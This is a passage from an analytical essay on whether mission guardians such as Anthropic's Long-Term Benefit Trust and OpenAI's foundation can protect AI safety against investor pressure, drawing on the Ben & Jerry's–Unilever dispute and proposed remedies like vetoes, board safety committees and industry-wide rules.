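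Revenue had grown 45% in three months, so 13 years is a pessimistic figure. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand before its listing, which, together with the $117 billion it kept from the share sales, covers a little over a quarter of its commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers now have several reasons to want it to grow fast. Zinner reports that Broadcom, already a supplier and a potential lender, also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. If Anthropic slowed down and lost sales, Broadcom could lose money as a supplier, as a shareholder and, if it had made a loan, as a lender.

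AI developers are more like young, research-intensive companies than old foundation-owned ones. Studies of staggered boards and extra votes suggest that protection can help young, research-intensive companies, so it may help AI developers too. But those studies measured investment, patents and market value, and a developer could do well on all three and still release a dangerous model.

### Owners who want growth

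Most enterprise foundations gain when their companies make money. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use Hershey and Novo Nordisk to explain why. Hershey's trustees need income for a school, and would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other aims ahead of profit. One of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four objectives is to provide a stable basis for its companies' business and research. The other three, which all need dividends, are to support medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

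Mission guardians, who can override investors to protect a company's stated purpose, may have to give up profit to do so. Suppose a company delays a product for safety reasons and loses 2 billion in profit. A foundation that owns 28% of the company, as Novo Nordisk's does, bears 560 million of the loss, which it could have spent on research. Anthropic's trust bears none of the loss because it has no claim on the profits. Its trustees can therefore accept a delay more easily, but they also have less reason to check whether it is worth the lost profit.

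OpenAI's foundation falls between the two. It owns 26% of the company, so the same delay would cost it $520 million. Fried and Reiter think this stake could make the foundation's directors less willing to give up profit, because they decide which causes receive the money.

Bosch, the clothing company Patagonia and the software maker Mozilla also have controllers with a purpose beyond profit. But Fried and Reiter point out that these companies have no outside investors seeking a return, so they do not face the same conflict.

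### The case against guardians

Fried and Reiter argue that a company with mission guardians relies on three beliefs: that it should be run partly for society's benefit, that directors chosen by investors cannot be trusted to do this, and that people who answer only to themselves can represent society. They accept that AI could seriously threaten humanity and that governments have limited ability to regulate it. They object mainly to the third belief.

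A company can reward managers for profit by giving them shares, but it cannot similarly reward guardians for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that well enough. The usual criticism is that guardians will therefore do too little and give way to investors, founders and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much. If investors cannot remove them and no reward guides them, they can harm the investors and set back their own cause. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble".

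They know of three companies that had guardians and a mission in sharp conflict with investors' interests from the start: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. In their view, the first two cases went badly for both the investors and the mission. At OpenAI, they argue, the failed dismissal of Sam Altman endangered investors, and several safety-minded researchers later left.

Anthropic had not had such a crisis, and Fried and Reiter think one reason may be that a large majority of shareholders could then overrule the trust. They call this power the "kill switch" and expect it to make guardians more careful even if nobody uses it. They also think shareholders would hesitate to use it when humanity really was at risk, because shareholders would share the guardians' worry or fear public criticism. But Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the power makes guardians less able to protect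 society.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to fill only two of the company's 11 board seats. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only by one another. They were responsible for the company's social mission and could block uses of the brand that they reasonably judged inconsistent with its essential character. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

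The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades. The independent directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. Then in July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory by not renewing its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. Unilever opposed the decision, and the chief executive it had appointed added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. Ben & Jerry's board publicly disowned that promise.

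At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The licensee sued over the directors' attempt to end his sales, and Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving him the rights to run the business in Israel and the occupied territory for as long as he wished.

The directors sued Unilever twice. In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge these changes.

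### How much one ice cream company proves

Fried and Reiter blame the guardians for more of Unilever's losses than the evidence supports. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results at about the same time. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss over the following months at $20–26 billion, but even more unrelated news could have affected the price over that longer period. Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive resigned, but a Reuters headline they cite links his departure to a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor. The states' sales of Unilever securities are better evidence of harm because the states cited the boycott as their reason for selling. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected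 to one of the disputes he discusses.

The directors did win some concessions when they settled their first lawsuit. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and, after a later amendment, $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years. The two sides then disputed these promises too, and an arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably rejected the first groups Mittal chose.

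In *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, Van den Hoek (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same case. She found that giving independent directors formal control had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the social mission far better than contractual promises. Her article came out before Magnum removed the directors, which weakens her conclusion. Still, the arrangement lasted 25 years, longer than many founders keep control of listed companies.

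It is also unclear whether the directors failed because they had too much power or too little. They could anger Unilever's customers and investors with an announcement but could not stop Unilever from transferring the Israeli business. If they had controlled the assets as well as the brand, the sales might have ended. The table shows that the guardians at all three companies depended on people who could defeat them.

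| Guardians | What they controlled | Who could defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors, 2021 | The social mission and uses of the brand | Unilever, which controlled operations and could transfer the business |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | The whole company | Employees who could leave and a partner ready to hire them |
| Anthropic's trust, 2026 | The election of four of seven directors, one with a further approval | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

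Three companies are too few to estimate how often guardians cause a crisis. Even if each had only a 20% chance of a crisis, at least two would have one about 10% of the time. Fried and Reiter also leave out Novo Nordisk and Hershey because their missions fit investors' interests. That is reasonable, but for many years Ben & Jerry's mission also seemed to fit investors' interests. Van den Hoek argues that the company's political image helped drive its early commercial success. The conflict may have become sharp only when the directors took up a new cause.

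Investors' losses are also the wrong measure of success for a guardian meant to protect everyone else. Suppose a delay costs investors 10 billion but removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the public 5 trillion. The public's expected benefit is 50 billion, so the guardian should accept the delay. Fried and Reiter do not claim to know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society.

The case does show that a vague purpose can lead to a lawsuit when no one is responsible for settling disputes over it. The company's listed priorities included sustainability, support for nonprofits and opposition to certain farming methods, and its charter called the mission nonpartisan. The directors thought the mission covered a territorial conflict, and Unilever disagreed. Neither side could appeal to a specialist regulator like the one that supervises Danish foundations, so they went to court.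 A purpose such as "the long-term benefit of humanity" leaves even more room for disagreement.

### Too strong or too weak?

Other critics worry that Anthropic's trust has too little power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that if shareholders could overrule the trust, the threat alone might keep the trustees from doing anything shareholders disliked. At the time, Anthropic had not said how large a majority shareholders would need. AI Lab Watch feared that Amazon and Google might hold much of the stock needed, and asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement.

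One reader replied that a limited power is still a power, and that the trust would be powerless only if investors could easily block it, for example by a simple majority. Another pointed to OpenAI's board, which had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. The disagreement is partly about what "powerless" means, since a trust may be able to influence many ordinary decisions and still lose the most important one.

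Anthropic's listing changed both sides of this debate. Anthropic has published the agreement. Outside investors can almost certainly no longer remove the trust by themselves, so Gioino's headline about a mission Wall Street can veto no longer describes the company. Those investors have also lost much of the protection that Fried and Reiter praised.

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that any such design can hold for long. Fried and Reiter cite his 2023 argument that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" when a company needs so much investment. In 2024 he warned that state attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits well. Two of them oversee OpenAI's foundation. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier 2026) is a discussion with Tallarita about what could make a safety commitment last when it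 conflicts with profit.

In *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) contrasts OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures with the usual way of financing startups. Fried and Reiter cite an earlier version that explains how investors can gain influence by paying in stages, as Google could through its conditional funding of Anthropic. A founder the company cannot do without has similar power.

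Tallarita's objection is the stronger one for now, because it does not depend on who the guardians are. Fried and Reiter also think OpenAI's guardians are unlikely to cause another crisis soon and may instead be tempted to put profit or growth first. They warn about the longer term, since nobody in 2000 expected Ben & Jerry's directors to fight their owner over Israel.

### What Anthropic's conduct shows

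Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell, says the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly (Ortutay, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Speeches are weak evidence by that standard. Dario Amodei spoke of an "obsession with safety" at the listing ceremony (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026), but Mowshowitz found only a brief mention of existential risk in the filing for investors.

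In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but found it unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. In June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with extra safeguards.

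Holding back the model probably cost Anthropic some sales, so the decision is better evidence than a speech. But it does not show that the company's ownership was the reason. If customers had used the model for serious attacks, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and new regulation, so a company that cared only about profit might also have held it back.

The trustees' part in such decisions is hard to judge. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. As far as is known, the trust acts mainly through the directors it elects. The trustees' involvement in a restriction would be evidence of their power only if the managers had wanted a wider release and the trustees or those directors had prevented it.

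However, the trust already had the right to elect most of Anthropic's board when the company weakened a safety commitment in February 2026, and that right did not prevent the change. Anthropic had promised to pause work on a model that could be classified as dangerous. Fried and Reiter cite a Wall Street Journal report that it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

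This does not prove that the trustees were weak, because they may have agreed with it. If four rivals are selling equally dangerous models, a fifth company that pauses may protect few people and lose customers and influence. But a company can use the same reasoning to excuse almost any retreat, since it can nearly always find a competitor doing something similar.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to the pace of research. Mowshowitz reports that it will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but considers other measures to slow AI development useless unless the whole industry adopts them. He also says that its core business plan is to have AI help improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. Its founders and trust can protect it from shareholders, but not from this competition. We would expect the same position from a company that sincerely wants a collective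 slowdown and from one that does not want to bear the losses that restraint would bring.

The trust's choice of directors gives a more direct hint about its independence. According to Fried and Reiter, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, was one of the four directors the trust had chosen by April 2026. By October, according to loops, ordinary shareholders elected her instead, and the trust's directors all came from outside the founding group. Outsiders should find it easier to challenge the managers, but the public record contains no decision in which these directors clearly did.

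### Proposed remedies

Publishing the rules is the easiest remedy, and Anthropic has largely done this for its trust. Secrecy had previously hidden important limits on the trust's power. Until 2026, Anthropic's charter allowed an unpublished agreement to require that certain decisions have the consent of either 61% of directors or one director chosen by investors. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of the board, so they could not make those decisions alone. The charter no longer contained this rule by October, according to loops. Outsiders can now read the trust agreement but cannot enforce it, and no document can show how brave the trustees will be. Kevin Frazier, quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the arrangement a gamble on the trustees' character and notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees.

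Specific vetoes would let guardians stop one decision without replacing the board. OpenAI's foundation can block changes to the company's stated purpose and certain major transactions. Before the listing, Anthropic's trust was entitled only to five days' notice of some transactions. Ben & Jerry's directors could veto uses of the brand, but Unilever got around this by transferring the Israeli business. A veto over a model's public release would have a similar gap if the company could still use the model internally or license it to a partner. A broad veto is harder to avoid than a narrow one, but it lets guardians interfere with almost anything.

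The law professors Jennifer Fan and Xuan-Thao Nguyen favour a safety committee on the board. OpenAI's foundation already has one that can halt a release, but such a committee depends on what managers tell it. Fried and Reiter cite a report that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch only after it happened. A committee therefore needs the right to see test results before a launch, its own technical staff and enough time to use both. It should also have members who do not sit on the company's board.

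Outside supervision would make guardians answer to someone. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out in Ortutay's article that a public benefit corporation can refuse a buyer it considers harmful, even at a very high price. But experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure its own public benefit. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argues that the mission needs mechanisms to support it and suggests an independent evaluator. The evaluator could compare the company's promises with its conduct, provided that the company did not choose it or control the evidence. Denmark's foundation regulator is only a partial example, because it has no experience of deciding whether an AI model is safe.

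None of these measures would restrain a rival that had not adopted them. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good, because other companies will take the business they give up. Suppose a three-month delay costs a developer 4 billion if it waits alone, because customers switch to rivals, but only 1 billion if all developers have to wait. Guardians willing to give up to 2 billion for safety would accept the delay only if it applied to every developer.

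Dario Amodei proposed such rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). They include compulsory outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. That risk is real because large developers can afford tests that small ones cannot. Ownership would still affect how well common rules worked, because each company would decide how hard to lobby against them and how honestly to report its results.
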